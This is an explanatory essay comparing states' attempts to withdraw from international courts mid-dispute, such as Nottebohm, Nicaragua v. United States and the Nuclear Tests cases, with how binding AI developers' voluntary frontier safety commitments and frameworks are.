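# What states withdrawing from tribunals mid-dispute teach about binding AI commitments

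## How states accept a tribunal, how they leave, and what an AI safety commitment is

An international court or tribunal decides legal disputes between states, or between a state and a private party. Unlike a national court, it generally has no power over a state that has not agreed to its authority. This agreement is called consent to jurisdiction, and a state can often limit it, let it lapse or withdraw it. Between 1973 and 2026, several states tried to do so when a case was already pending or clearly expected. Their attempts involved the International Court of Justice, regional human rights courts, the International Criminal Court and arbitral tribunals. The outcomes depended heavily on what the state had originally signed and when it left.

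Companies that build the most capable AI systems have made promises with a similar weakness. They have said publicly that they will test their models for dangerous abilities and hold a model back if the safeguards fall short. For the most part, no law required these promises, and the companies wrote the terms themselves. A company's safety policy is not a treaty between states, so the court cases cannot settle what will happen to these promises. But the cases provide half a century of evidence about which arrangements kept a promise in force after the party that made it wanted to leave.

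### Why a court needs consent

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague has 15 judges and began work in 1946 as the principal judicial organ of the United Nations. It hears disputes between states, but it cannot take one up on its own initiative, and the states involved must consent. In a published introduction to its work, the court explains that consent is required because states are sovereign and free to choose how they resolve their disputes.

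Consent also limits what the judges may decide. In *Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, a speech she gave as the Court's president, Donoghue (2021) discussed Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia over the war of 1992–95. The only valid basis for consent was the Genocide Convention, so the judges could decide whether the atrocities amounted to genocide but could not rule on other breaches of international law. Donoghue thought the Court would lose credibility if it went beyond what states had agreed to. She added that it must also give applicant states a full hearing wherever it has jurisdiction. These two duties conflict when a state tries to leave mid-case.

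A state can give its consent in four main ways.

- An optional clause declaration is a standing acceptance of the ICJ under Article 36(2) of its Statute, the treaty that governs the Court. It applies towards any other state that has made the same acceptance. By Donoghue's estimate in 2021, about 30% of the Court's contentious cases had relied mainly on such declarations. Iceland deposited one in February 2026, which brought the number of participating states to 75, according to Karsu (2026), in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ’s Compulsory Jurisdiction*.
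- A treaty clause sends disputes about a particular treaty to a court. More than 300 treaties name the ICJ in this way, and treaties account for roughly 40% of its cases. A few, such as the Pact of Bogotá among American states, cover legal disputes between their members in general.
- In a special agreement, two states jointly submit a dispute that already exists. Both know what they are putting before the judges, which leaves less room for later regret. About 15% of cases have come this way. A state can also accept jurisdiction after an opponent has filed without any basis for suing it, though few do.
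- A contract or investment treaty can let a foreign company or investor take the state to arbitration, a hearing before privately appointed judges. The treaty clause usually works as an open offer, which the investor accepts by bringing a claim.

Except under a special agreement, a state consents before it knows what the dispute will be. It accepts the risk that other states will sue it in exchange for the ability to sue them. Donoghue acknowledged that governments worry about disputes they never foresaw.

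Many states therefore attach conditions to their acceptance. A reservation keeps certain disputes out of the court's reach. Guatemala's declaration of 1947, for example, excluded its quarrel with Britain over Belize unless the judges would decide it on grounds of fairness. Other conditions govern how a state can leave or change its terms. Guatemala accepted the Court for five years, while Liechtenstein accepted it in 1950 for as long as it did not revoke the declaration, with a notice period of one year between announcing a withdrawal or change and its taking effect. Botswana kept much more freedom. Its declaration, reproduced in the Dutch government's treaty database Verdragenbank, reserves a right to add, amend or withdraw reservations with effect from the moment it notifies the UN Secretary-General. Although all these states accepted compulsory jurisdiction, an opponent can rely on some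 of their acceptances much more than others when a dispute breaks out.

### Leaving before, during and after a case

The effect of a withdrawal depends mostly on whether it comes before or after seisin, the moment a case is formally before a court. Seisin normally occurs on the day the applicant files.

If a state's consent ends before the applicant files the case, the applicant can no longer use it. A state that expects a lawsuit therefore has a reason to leave early, and an opponent that hears of the plan has a reason to file at once. A notice period helps the opponent because the old consent remains in force until the period ends. If the state has reserved a right to change its consent immediately, the opponent may get no warning.

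Under the pending-case rule, a state cannot end a case by withdrawing its consent after the applicant has filed. It may still change its consent for later disputes. Germany did so on 29 October 2025, when it deposited an amended declaration with Nicaragua's case over Gaza pending since March 2024. Marquardt (2026), in *Necessitated Negotiations*, describes the amendment as a response to that case and criticises it as a retreat from judicial settlement. The amendment may prevent similar cases against Germany in the future, but it cannot by itself end Nicaragua's case.

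A state gains even less by leaving the Court after judgment. ICJ judgments are final, without appeal, and binding on the parties, and each UN member has undertaken in the UN Charter to comply with them. Leaving does not cancel these obligations. Britain's 2017 amendment likewise applied to future cases. In *International Court of Justice*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Duncan (2017) reported the change and noted that the Marshall Islands' case against Britain over nuclear disarmament had ended the previous October. Britain had won that case on jurisdiction, and its new terms made a second such case harder to bring.

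### Nottebohm and the pending-case rule

The leading authority for the pending-case rule is the Nottebohm case. Liechtenstein filed it at the ICJ on 17 December 1951, claiming that Guatemala had unlawfully detained, interned and expelled Friedrich Nottebohm, a Liechtenstein national, and confiscated his assets. Guatemala's five-year acceptance of the court's jurisdiction expired forty days later, at the end of 26 January 1952.

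Guatemala sent no lawyers. In a letter of September 1952, its foreign minister argued that the Court had lost all power over Guatemala when the five years ended, and that domestic law now prevented the government from appearing. The minister also defended the short term, saying it protected future governments from disputes whose origins nobody could have foreseen. Guatemala offered to negotiate and said it was considering a new declaration.

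The International Court of Justice's *Nottebohm Case* (1953) records that the judges unanimously rejected Guatemala's objection. They first had to establish that they could decide the question. Under Article 36(6) of the Statute, the Court settles any dispute about whether it has jurisdiction. Guatemala read this narrowly, as a power to decide only whether a claim fell into one of the listed subject categories. The judges found no such limit in the text. They added that general international law had recognised since the nineteenth-century *Alabama* arbitration that a tribunal may rule on its own jurisdiction, unless the parties agree otherwise. Without this power, a state could stop a case by announcing that it had left.

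On the expiry itself, the judges separated the opening of a case from its conduct. The two states' declarations govern whether an application can open a case. Both were in force on 17 December 1951, so Liechtenstein's application did open one. From then on the Court's Statute and Rules governed the proceedings, and the end of a declaration, "by reason of the expiry of the period or by denunciation", could not remove jurisdiction that already existed. (Denunciation is the formal word for a state's withdrawal from a legal undertaking.)

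Guatemala's acceptance expired on a date set five years earlier, so the judges did not need to mention denunciation to decide the case. Their reasoning applies equally to a deliberate exit, because it depends on the state of the law on the day of filing, not on why the consent later ended. The judges also observed that before 1952 Guatemala had never indicated, in its declaration or elsewhere, that expiry would stop pending cases. They did not have to say what would happen if a state wrote such a term into its acceptance from the start.

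Guatemala then returned to the case. The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 6 April 1955* (1955) lists an agent and counsel on its behalf. The pending-case rule had only made Guatemala go through a hearing, and Guatemala won. The judges held the claim inadmissible because Nottebohm's ties to Liechtenstein were too weak.

### The default rules for leaving a treaty

States often accept a tribunal's jurisdiction by treaty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rules for leaving a treaty. Under Article 54, a state may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree.

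Some treaties have no exit clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave such a treaty only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

Under Article 70, a state that leaves a treaty no longer has to perform it, but its departure does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations that the treaty has already created. A state that owes compensation for damage it did in March still owes it after leaving in June. The parties can agree to different terms, such as a survival clause, which keeps chosen obligations in force after a party has left, sometimes for years.

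Higher costs alone do not give a state another ground for leaving a treaty. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can invoke changed circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do.

The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and war crimes, has a similar exit clause. The Associated Press (2026) reported in June that Niger's withdrawal would take effect twelve months after receipt of its letter, and that the court would keep jurisdiction over crimes committed before then. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke its notice before it takes effect. Hungary moved to leave the court in 2025 but reversed course after Viktor Orbán lost power in the April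 2026 elections.

Optional clause declarations are not treaties in the ordinary sense, so these articles apply to them at most by analogy. A state can also bind itself without a treaty. A binding unilateral declaration is a public statement that creates a legal obligation because the state intended it to. The ICJ considered such declarations in the disputes over France's nuclear tests. Estoppel also stops a party from going back on a clear statement that another party has relied on to its detriment.

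### What AI developers have promised

A voluntary AI safety commitment is an AI developer's public promise, not required by law, to test, restrict or delay its models. The best-known joint example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover the most capable ("frontier") models and which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more have joined. They promised to define intolerable levels of risk, to publish how they would stay below them, and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those levels. The commitments name no court or arbitrator. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes the document as a private-sector proposal that nobody has enacted.

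The published plans that Seoul called for are frontier safety frameworks. Each sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found twelve such frameworks. Typically, the developer sets a threshold, such as the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and tests its models against it. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger security and safeguards, and if these are not good enough, the developer stops. Under OpenAI's framework, for instance, the company will not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

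Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. All twelve include provisions for revising them. OpenAI describes its framework as a living document, and Microsoft's states that better science may remove the need for existing requirements. Under the version of Anthropic's framework that METR compared, the board had to approve any change after consultation with a separate trust, and the change had to be published before it took effect. This procedure is slower than Microsoft's, but the company still makes the decision. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these documents, already lists a later version of Anthropic's policy.

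Developers have a fair reason to keep this power. The tests are new, and a framework fixed in 2023 could require a company to guard against the wrong danger. Guatemala's foreign minister made a similar argument for short commitments in 1952. But a company can use the same clause to correct an honest mistake or to drop a commitment that has become inconvenient, and outsiders may struggle to tell which it is doing. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks, with a median score of about 18%, and found the commitments too vague to determine whether companies had kept them.

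Some AI safety commitments are no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though they can change the framework if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

Promises by states and by AI developers are often easy to keep at first. Guatemala's declaration required little of it until Liechtenstein filed a case almost five years later, and a pledge to withhold a dangerous model requires little of a developer until it has such a model and a competitor is about to release one. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to open their models to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had reportedly still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).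 When a promise becomes hard to keep, the party that made it may also have the power to change it. Once Liechtenstein had filed, Guatemala could no longer escape the case by changing its declaration. The Seoul commitments give nobody a way to file a case, so a developer that has signed them never loses the power to change its promise in this way.

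## The United States and Nicaragua, 1984: three days against a six-month notice period

On 6 April 1984, the United States changed its acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction to exclude disputes with Central American states. Nicaragua sued it three days later. The pending-case rule did not protect Nicaragua's application because the change came before the filing, whereas in the Nottebohm case Guatemala's consent expired after Liechtenstein had filed. Nicaragua relied instead on a promise in the American declaration accepting jurisdiction to give six months' notice before terminating the declaration.

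### The declaration, the letter and the application

The United States made its optional clause declaration on 14 August 1946. The declaration was to remain in force for five years, and then until six months after notice of termination. The most important of its reservations here, the multilateral treaty reservation, excluded disputes under a treaty among several states unless all the parties "affected by the decision" were also before the Court.

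The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations wrote in its 1946 report that the six-month notice clause had the effect of "a renunciation of any intention to withdraw our obligation" when a lawsuit threatened. The senators therefore knew that the United States was giving up the option of leaving when it expected a case, and nobody criticised the clause in the floor debate. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge at the Court in 1984, quoted the passage in his dissent, and Nicaragua's lawyers stressed it too. An AI developer that promised a waiting period before weakening its safety policy would be giving up much the same option.

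By the spring of 1984 the Reagan administration was backing the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and mines had damaged ships in Nicaraguan ports. Nicaragua complained to the UN Security Council, where the United States used its veto. On Friday 6 April, Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to the UN Secretary-General. The letter was received at 5.55 p.m., according to a note to the published text, the U.S. Department of State's *United States* (1984).

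The Shultz letter excluded from the 1946 declaration any dispute with a Central American state or connected with events in Central America. The exclusion was to take effect immediately, "notwithstanding the terms of the aforesaid declaration", and last for two years. Shultz's stated reason was the Contadora process, the regional peace negotiations then under way.

Nicaragua filed its application on Monday 9 April, accusing the United States of using force against it and intervening in its affairs. The two governments agreed on much of the law. Nicaragua conceded that if the letter was already effective on 9 April, the Court had no jurisdiction under the optional clause. Both sides apparently accepted the pending-case rule. With six months' notice, the exclusion would have begun only on 6 October 1984.

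The United States asked the Court to strike the case from its list at once. On 10 May the judges refused and ordered interim measures. According to the text circulated by the United Nations, they voted unanimously to tell the United States to stop blocking or endangering access to Nicaragua's ports, in particular by laying mines. They left jurisdiction for a full hearing in October.

### Nicaragua's own unfinished acceptance

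To use the American declaration, Nicaragua had to show that it had accepted "the same obligation". It pointed to a one-sentence declaration from 1929 "unconditionally" accepting the jurisdiction of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor. But Nicaragua had never finished ratifying the treaty establishing that court. In 1939 it telegraphed the League of Nations that the ratification document would follow, but the League never received the document.

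The International Court of Justice nevertheless found the declaration valid. The Court's Statute carries over old declarations "still in force", and the majority read these words to cover a declaration that had not expired, even if it had never become binding. They also relied on the fact that official publications had for decades listed Nicaragua among the states that had accepted compulsory jurisdiction, and Nicaragua had never objected. The finding was open to serious doubt. Many of those listings carried a footnote about the missing document, and Jennings thought it absurd to let a reference book settle a contested point of law (*Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Robert Jennings*).

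The United States also argued estoppel. It said American diplomats had relied on indications from Nicaraguan officials in 1943, 1955 and 1956 that Nicaragua was not bound. The judges answered that a foreign minister's remarks about a missing document and an ambassador's expression of doubt were far from enough to support an estoppel.

### Why the notice clause applied

The United States defended the Shultz letter by claiming that every state has an inherent right to modify its declaration at any time before a case is filed, and that the six-month notice period applied only to termination. It also argued that even if the notice period did apply, Nicaragua could not insist on it, because Nicaragua had never promised any notice itself.

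The judges first set aside the difference between modifying a declaration and terminating it. The letter was meant to free the United States from one group of disputes for two years, so it was in effect a partial and temporary termination. Schwebel agreed. If modifications were treated differently, a state could avoid almost any notice clause by leaving its declaration formally in place while removing its content.

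The International Court of Justice then considered what kind of promise a state makes when it declares that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction. A state need not make a declaration, and can attach conditions if it does. But the declaration creates a series of two-sided engagements with all the other states that have accepted the same obligation. The Court drew on its decisions about France's nuclear tests to reason that those states may rely on the declaration, and that good faith requires its maker to respect its terms.

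The United States kept its power to change or end the declaration, but it had promised, "freely and by its own choice", that any such change would take effect only after six months' notice. The judges called this promise an "inescapable obligation" towards the other states in the system. Nicaragua could rely on it because it was part of the American declaration, whether or not Nicaragua had made a similar promise.

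The United States' fallback argument relied on reciprocity, which normally concerns reservations. If a state that excludes border disputes from its acceptance of jurisdiction sues a state that excludes nothing over a border, the second state can invoke the first's exclusion, because their acceptances overlap only for other disputes. The United States wanted to apply the same principle to notice periods. Nicaragua's declaration had no end date, so the United States argued that Nicaragua could cancel it overnight and claimed the same freedom towards Nicaragua.

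The International Court of Justice rejected this for three separate reasons:

- Reciprocity concerns the scope and substance of what states have accepted, and does not extend to the formal conditions for creating or ending a commitment. A state can borrow a limit that its opponent has written down, but cannot use reciprocity as an excuse for breaking its own terms. Nicaragua's declaration contained no limit to borrow.
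- Nicaragua probably had no right to leave overnight in any case. By analogy with treaties that have no exit clause, good faith required a reasonable time for withdrawal from an open-ended declaration. The judges did not fix a period, because Nicaragua had not tried to withdraw. They said only that 6 to 9 April was not a reasonable time.
- The Court compares two declarations on the day a case is filed. Before then there are no parties and no defined dispute, so there is nothing to compare. It made no difference that one state might have had more freedom to leave at some earlier date.

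Nicaragua had also argued that the US Constitution did not allow a Secretary of State to alter the declaration by letter. The judges did not decide this, because even a valid letter could not take effect for six months.

### What the votes covered

In the judgment of 26 November 1984, the judges voted separately on each basis of jurisdiction.

| Question | Vote | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction under the optional clause | 11–5 | Mosler, Oda, Ago, Schwebel, Jennings |
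| Jurisdiction under the 1956 Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation | 14–2 | Ruda, Schwebel |
| Jurisdiction over the case on one basis or the other | 15–1 | Schwebel |
| Admissibility of the application | 16–0 | None |

The 1956 treaty also let Nicaragua sue, but only over breaches of that treaty, which dealt mainly with trade and shipping. Without the notice clause, Nicaragua would still have had a case, but a much smaller one.

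The 11–5 vote for optional clause jurisdiction understates the opposition to the Shultz letter, which at least twelve of the sixteen judges rejected. Mosler voted against such jurisdiction because he thought Nicaragua had never validly accepted it, but *Separate Opinion of Judge Mosler* finds the letter ineffective on the assumption that Nicaragua had. Although he accepted the American premise that reciprocity extends to time limits, he thought good faith prevented Nicaragua from leaving without notice, so reciprocity gave the United States no right to do so either.

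### The case for letting states leave at once

Jennings, the British judge, preferred to start from what states had done. He counted eleven times that governments had changed their declarations without having reserved the right to do so. At least six of the changes were meant to keep a particular subject away from the Court. Britain, for instance, narrowed its declaration to avoid litigation with Saudi Arabia over the Buraimi oasis. No state formally protested against the right to make any of the eleven changes. Jennings concluded that by 1984 every state could change or withdraw its declaration with immediate effect before a case was filed, even when it had a specific opponent in mind.

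He also thought the system treated its members unfairly. A state that had stayed out of the optional clause, and so had never risked being sued under it, could join at any moment and sue a state that had been exposed for decades. By Schwebel's count, only 47 of the 162 parties to the Statute had declarations in force. Jennings found it inequitable to hold the United States to six months' notice toward every state, including the many that had accepted no obligation themselves.

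*Separate Opinion of Judge Oda* lists 18 declarations that a state could end at any time by giving notice, and only 13 that ran for a fixed term or required advance notice. Several governments had gone further and reserved the right to exclude new categories of dispute immediately. Oda was astonished that the majority reasoned from the law of treaties, since a treaty that one party could rewrite at will would hardly be a treaty.

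However, Oda's tables also show a weakness in Jennings's argument. Most of the governments on Jennings's list had made declarations that lasted only until they gave notice, so they broke no promise by acting at once. The United States had promised six months' notice. The other governments' practice is good evidence that states value a quick exit and that others tolerate it, but much weaker evidence that a state can take back a quick exit it has given up in writing.

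Oda objected that it was unfair for Nicaragua to hold the United States to a duty it did not bear itself, if it could leave the Court's jurisdiction whenever it liked. Schwebel developed this into the fullest version of the American case. He thought it implausible that Nicaragua had bound itself forever in 1929, and found no state that the Court had effectively held to an open-ended declaration. Colombia and Paraguay had both ended theirs. Indonesia had left the United Nations, and with it the Court's Statute, on one day's notice at the start of 1965. Schwebel argued that if Nicaragua was equally free to leave, the United States could claim the same freedom against Nicaragua, while still owing other states six months' notice.

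These precedents are less clear than Schwebel suggested. Oda recorded that when Paraguay withdrew in 1938, six governments reserved their position on whether it could. Indonesia later resumed its seat, and everyone concerned agreed to treat its absence as a pause in cooperation. Schwebel also admitted that his approach would complicate matters, since a state's duty to give notice would vary with each potential opponent.

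Schwebel was more persuasive on consistency. He was prepared to hold the United States to its notice clause, and to the Senate report's explanation of it, provided the Court also enforced the terms of the declaration that protected the United States. According to the same report, a state could invoke any limit in its opponent's acceptance, and he read this as covering limits of time. The majority had also postponed a decision on another of those protections, the multilateral treaty reservation, although Nicaragua was relying on the UN Charter and its neighbours were not before the Court.

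The unfairness that troubled all three judges was real, but the United States could have avoided it. Britain had reserved the right to amend its reservations with immediate effect by notifying the UN, and the United States could have revised its own declaration on six months' notice at any time after 1951. Instead it kept its notice clause, which reassured other states, and tried to disregard it when one of them was about to rely on it. The majority's rule does not require any state to promise notice. Oda predicted that governments would respond to the ruling by either ending their declarations or deleting their notice clauses.

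### After the judgment

When Nicaragua filed, a State Department official told reporters that the United States would contest the Court's jurisdiction and abide by its decision on that question. After losing on jurisdiction, the United States announced on 18 January 1985 that it would take no further part in the case. The same day, the department released "Observations" on the judgment, later reprinted with a letter from its Legal Adviser, Robinson. They gave the 11–5 vote and the nationalities of the five judges in the minority, including the West German judge, Mosler.

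The Court's Statute allows a case to continue when one side stays away, provided the judges satisfy themselves that the claim is well founded. While the judges considered Nicaragua's claim, the United States acted to prevent future cases. In May 1985 it gave a year's notice to end the 1956 treaty, and on 7 October it gave notice to terminate the 1946 declaration, this time observing the six-month notice period. Oda's prediction had come true for the United States within a year, although neither step could affect the case Nicaragua had already brought.

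The court ruled on the merits on 27 June 1986. By twelve votes to three, with Oda, Schwebel and Jennings dissenting, it rejected the American claim of collective self-defence. It held that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the contras and by mining Nicaraguan waters, and that it owed compensation, the amount to be settled later. The court also applied the multilateral treaty reservation after all, which partly met Schwebel's complaint. The reservation prevented it from deciding claims under the UN Charter, but Nicaragua won under customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice.

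Nicaragua had won a judgment because of the notice clause, but the Court could not enforce it. In 1984 the judges had declined to consider whether the United States might ignore a ruling. Under the UN Charter, a state can turn to the Security Council if the losing state does not comply with a judgment. Nicaragua did, and on 28 October 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling for full compliance. The General Assembly then made a similar but non-binding call.

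Nicaragua pursued its claim for compensation until its voters replaced the government in 1990. The new president, Violeta Chamorro, wanted economic aid and better relations with the United States. In September 1991 Nicaragua told the Court it was dropping the claim. The Court removed the case from its list, and the United States never paid any compensation.

The United States has not made another optional clause declaration. Pomerance's *Seeking Judicial Legitimation in the Cold War* traces the American reassessment of the Court to the Nicaragua case, which Washington saw as an unjustified judicial intrusion into the Cold War. The United States again moved to withdraw during litigation in 2018, when Iran and the Palestinians brought separate treaty cases against it. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and the “World Court”* (2018) reports that the Trump administration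 announced it would withdraw from the treaties invoked in both cases after the Court had made a preliminary finding of jurisdiction over Iran's claims.

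## France and the nuclear tests cases, 1973–1974: leaving the court but bound by public statements

A decade before the Shultz letter, France tried to leave the ICJ while two cases against it were pending. Australia and New Zealand wanted the Court to stop French nuclear tests in the Pacific. France refused to take part and withdrew its consent. Without deciding whether they had jurisdiction, the judges held that France's president and ministers had publicly promised to end the tests, that this promise was legally binding, and that Australia and New Zealand therefore had nothing left to sue for.

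### How France left

France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia every year from 1966 to 1972 except 1969. Its main site, Mururoa atoll, lies about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. Australia complained of radioactive fallout on its territory, and France replied that the amounts were negligible.

France had prepared for a lawsuit before the tests began. In his dissenting opinion, Judge de Castro (1974) recalled that six weeks before the first test, France had added a reservation to its optional clause declaration that excluded disputes about "activities connected with national defence". He thought the reservation plainly covered the tests.

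Australia and New Zealand filed their cases on 9 May 1973. Australia relied first on the General Act for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes, a 1928 treaty that sent legal disputes to the ICJ's predecessor. Both France and Australia had joined it in 1931. France considered the treaty useless as a basis for jurisdiction after the end of the League of Nations. De Castro disagreed, and added that the national defence reservation did not carry over to it. France had attached that reservation to its other consent to jurisdiction seven years before the cases were filed, but had not narrowed or withdrawn its consent under the General Act.

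In a letter of 16 May 1973, France told the Court that the Court manifestly lacked jurisdiction. France appointed no agent and asked the judges to strike out the case. On 22 June the judges voted eight to six for interim measures, under which France was to avoid nuclear tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory. France held another series of tests that July and August, and one more between June and September 1974.

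On 2 January 1974, France also withdrew its consent to the court's jurisdiction by cancelling its optional clause declaration (International Court of Justice, 1974) and denouncing the General Act in a letter. Under the Nottebohm ruling, neither step could end the cases that Australia and New Zealand had filed almost eight months earlier.

### The announcements that ended the cases

By mid-1974 France was ready to move its tests underground, and its officials began to say so. The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974) sets out six such statements.

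| Date in 1974 | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | President's office | France would be able to move to underground tests after the summer series |
| 10 June | Embassy in New Zealand | The summer's atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events" |
| 25 July | President, at a press conference | This round of atmospheric tests would be the last |
| 16 August | Defence minister, on television | The government had done its best to make the 1974 atmospheric tests the last |
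| 25 September | Foreign minister, at the UN | France had taken steps to continue its programme underground from the following year |
| 11 October | Defence minister, at a press conference | There would be no atmospheric tests in 1975 |

Australia did not think this was enough. Its Attorney-General, Lionel Murphy, told the judges in July that the first announcement was not "a firm, explicit and binding undertaking". In September he told the Australian Senate that France could still legally resume atmospheric tests whenever it chose.

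The majority used Murphy's argument against Australia. They reasoned that if a binding assurance from France would have satisfied Australia, then Australia's real aim was to end the tests, and a ruling that they were unlawful was only a means to that end. They then found that the French statements, taken together, amounted to such an assurance, so Australia had obtained what it wanted and no dispute remained for the Court to decide. On 20 December 1974, the Court held by nine votes to six that Australia's claim "no longer has any object", and it decided New Zealand's case the same way. It did not reopen the hearings to let Australia comment on the statements France had made after July.

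Four of the dissenters, Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues, pointed out in their *Joint Dissenting Opinion* that Australia had formally asked the Court to declare the tests unlawful. The majority had treated this request as merely an argument for Australia's other request, an order to stop the tests. The difference mattered to Australia because a judgment on legality could have limited what France could do, whatever its ministers later said.

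The majority allowed Australia to ask the Court to examine the situation again if the basis of the judgment were ever affected, and France's denunciation of the General Act would not by itself prevent this. To that extent the judges protected the pending cases against France's withdrawal, although they had never confirmed that France's consent covered those cases.

### When a public statement binds a state

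The 1974 judgments remain the main authority on binding unilateral declarations. In 2006 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, restated the rules in ten principles. Under the International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006), a declaration binds a state if it meets these conditions:

- The state makes it publicly. This is mainly evidence that the state means to commit itself, and a note addressed to a single government can also be enough.
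- The terms are clear and specific. If their scope is in doubt, a court must read them narrowly, because they limit the state's freedom.
- The speaker has authority to commit the state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have it automatically. Other ministers and officials may have it within their own fields.
- The state intends the declaration to bind it.

The declaration can bind the state that makes it even if other states do not accept it, reply to it, give anything in return or act on it. It can be spoken or written. It can also be made through a series of statements, as in the French case, even if no single statement would have been enough.

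Intention to be bound is the hardest condition to establish, because governments rarely announce that they are creating a legal obligation. The judges inferred France's intention from its officials' statements and the circumstances in which they made them. The president represented France internationally, and he and his ministers were addressing the world about the tests before the Court. France had to expect that other states would rely on what they said.

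The judges also noticed that France had dropped a qualification. Its June note to New Zealand included the words "in the normal course of events", which would have allowed France some exceptions. The defence minister did not repeat those words at his October press conference, and when someone pointed this out, he agreed that he had left them out. The judges concluded that any condition the phrase implied no longer applied.

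### The limits of a promise

Twelve years later, a chamber of the International Court of Justice (1986) had to decide whether another president's statement to the press had bound his country. Mali and Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) had fought over their border in December 1974, and the Organization of African Unity had set up a commission to mediate. In April 1975 Mali's president told the news agency France-Presse that his government would comply even if the commission decided that the border ran through Bamako, Mali's capital, which lies far from the disputed area.

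Burkina Faso argued that this remark committed Mali to the commission's proposals. Mali called the remark "a witticism of the kind regularly uttered at press conferences". The commission could not issue binding decisions and never completed its work.

The chamber agreed with Mali. It reasoned that whether a statement binds a state depends on the state's intention, and that a court must be especially cautious when the statement is addressed to nobody in particular. The two governments could easily have signed an agreement to accept the commission's conclusions, but had not. France, by contrast, maintained in 1974 that its tests were lawful. Negotiating a settlement with Australia or New Zealand would have undermined that claim, so France could commit itself only through a public announcement.

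The comparison shows that the rule is less predictable than the list of conditions suggests. Both presidents had full authority and spoke publicly to journalists, and the Malian president's words were, if anything, more emphatic. The outcome depended on whether a more formal way of making the commitment had been available.

Even a binding declaration commits a state only to what its wording covers. On 13 June 1995, France's president announced a final series of eight underground tests in the South Pacific. New Zealand tried to reopen its case under a paragraph of the 1974 judgment. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Order of 22 September 1995* (1995) reports that the judges dismissed the request because it fell outside that paragraph. France had promised to stop testing in the atmosphere, and underground tests did not break that promise. The vote was twelve to three, according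 to Kelly, who reported for Reuter that New Zealand's prime minister, Jim Bolger, called the decision purely technical. The decision was also a foreseeable result of treating a press announcement as a substitute for a judgment. New Zealand never obtained a ruling on whether nuclear testing in the region was lawful, so it could enforce only the wording France had chosen.

### Taking a declaration back

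The 1974 judgment did not say that France could never change its position. The judges found only that France had not reserved "an arbitrary power of reconsideration". The Commission turned this into its tenth principle, under which a state may not revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. Three factors help to decide whether a revocation is arbitrary, and the list is open-ended:

- what the declaration itself provides about revocation;
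- how far those to whom the state owes the obligation have relied on it;
- how far circumstances have fundamentally changed.

The first factor gives the state a lot of control. A government that wants an easy exit can write one into its declaration, just as some governments reserve the right to amend their optional clause declarations with immediate effect. The Commission's principles apply only to states, not to AI developers. Even if they applied to developers, one that had followed the revision clause in its own safety framework would have a strong defense against the charge of acting arbitrarily.

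France's announcement was binding even if Australia did not rely on it. But if France had later revoked the announcement, any steps Australia had taken because of it would have counted against France. A state that wants to hold another to a promise therefore benefits from acting on it and keeping a record of doing so.

The third factor is narrower than it sounds, because the Commission ties it to the strict limits of Article 62 of the Vienna Convention.

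The principles are not a treaty, and the Commission had few cases to draw on. Domestic and international law can also treat the same commitment differently. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent Venezuela a note about Venezuela's sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. The note was later set aside under Colombian law because the minister lacked the authority to write it, but Colombia did not dispute the commitment internationally.

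### Did France intend to bind itself?

The most serious criticism of the 1974 judgments is that the majority found an intention to be legally bound that France never had. De Castro accepted that the French statements were clear, formal and repeated, and that the government seriously meant to stop atmospheric testing. But he distinguished between announcing a policy, making a moral promise and taking on a legal obligation. He saw no sign that France had done the last, particularly on a matter of national defence, and thought it regarded its statements as political.

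Rubin (1977), in *The International Legal Effects of Unilateral Declarations*, also objected that, by his count, only six of the fifteen judges supported the paragraphs setting out the new rule. Five disagreed and four took no position. He found very little earlier authority for the rule, and some of what he found went against it. When Egypt issued a declaration on the Suez Canal in 1957, France told the UN Security Council that a unilateral declaration could be amended or annulled in the same way it had been issued. It is hard to believe that a government with this view thought in 1974 that it was giving up the right to change its mind.

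*Legal Effects of Unilateral Declarations* (McWhinney, 1977), a reply to Rubin, defended the judgments on practical grounds. It argued that six votes was a respectable number for a new rule on a divided court, and that the judgments helped repair the political damage done by the interim measures of 1973. It added that all the evidence suggested the states making such declarations had welcomed the legal effect the Court gave them. McWhinney also quoted Ignacio-Pinto, a judge in the majority, who had feared that continuing the case would set off a "general flight from the jurisdiction of the Court". Franck (1975), in *Word Made Law*, similarly thought that nuclear powers might well have ignored a ruling against them.

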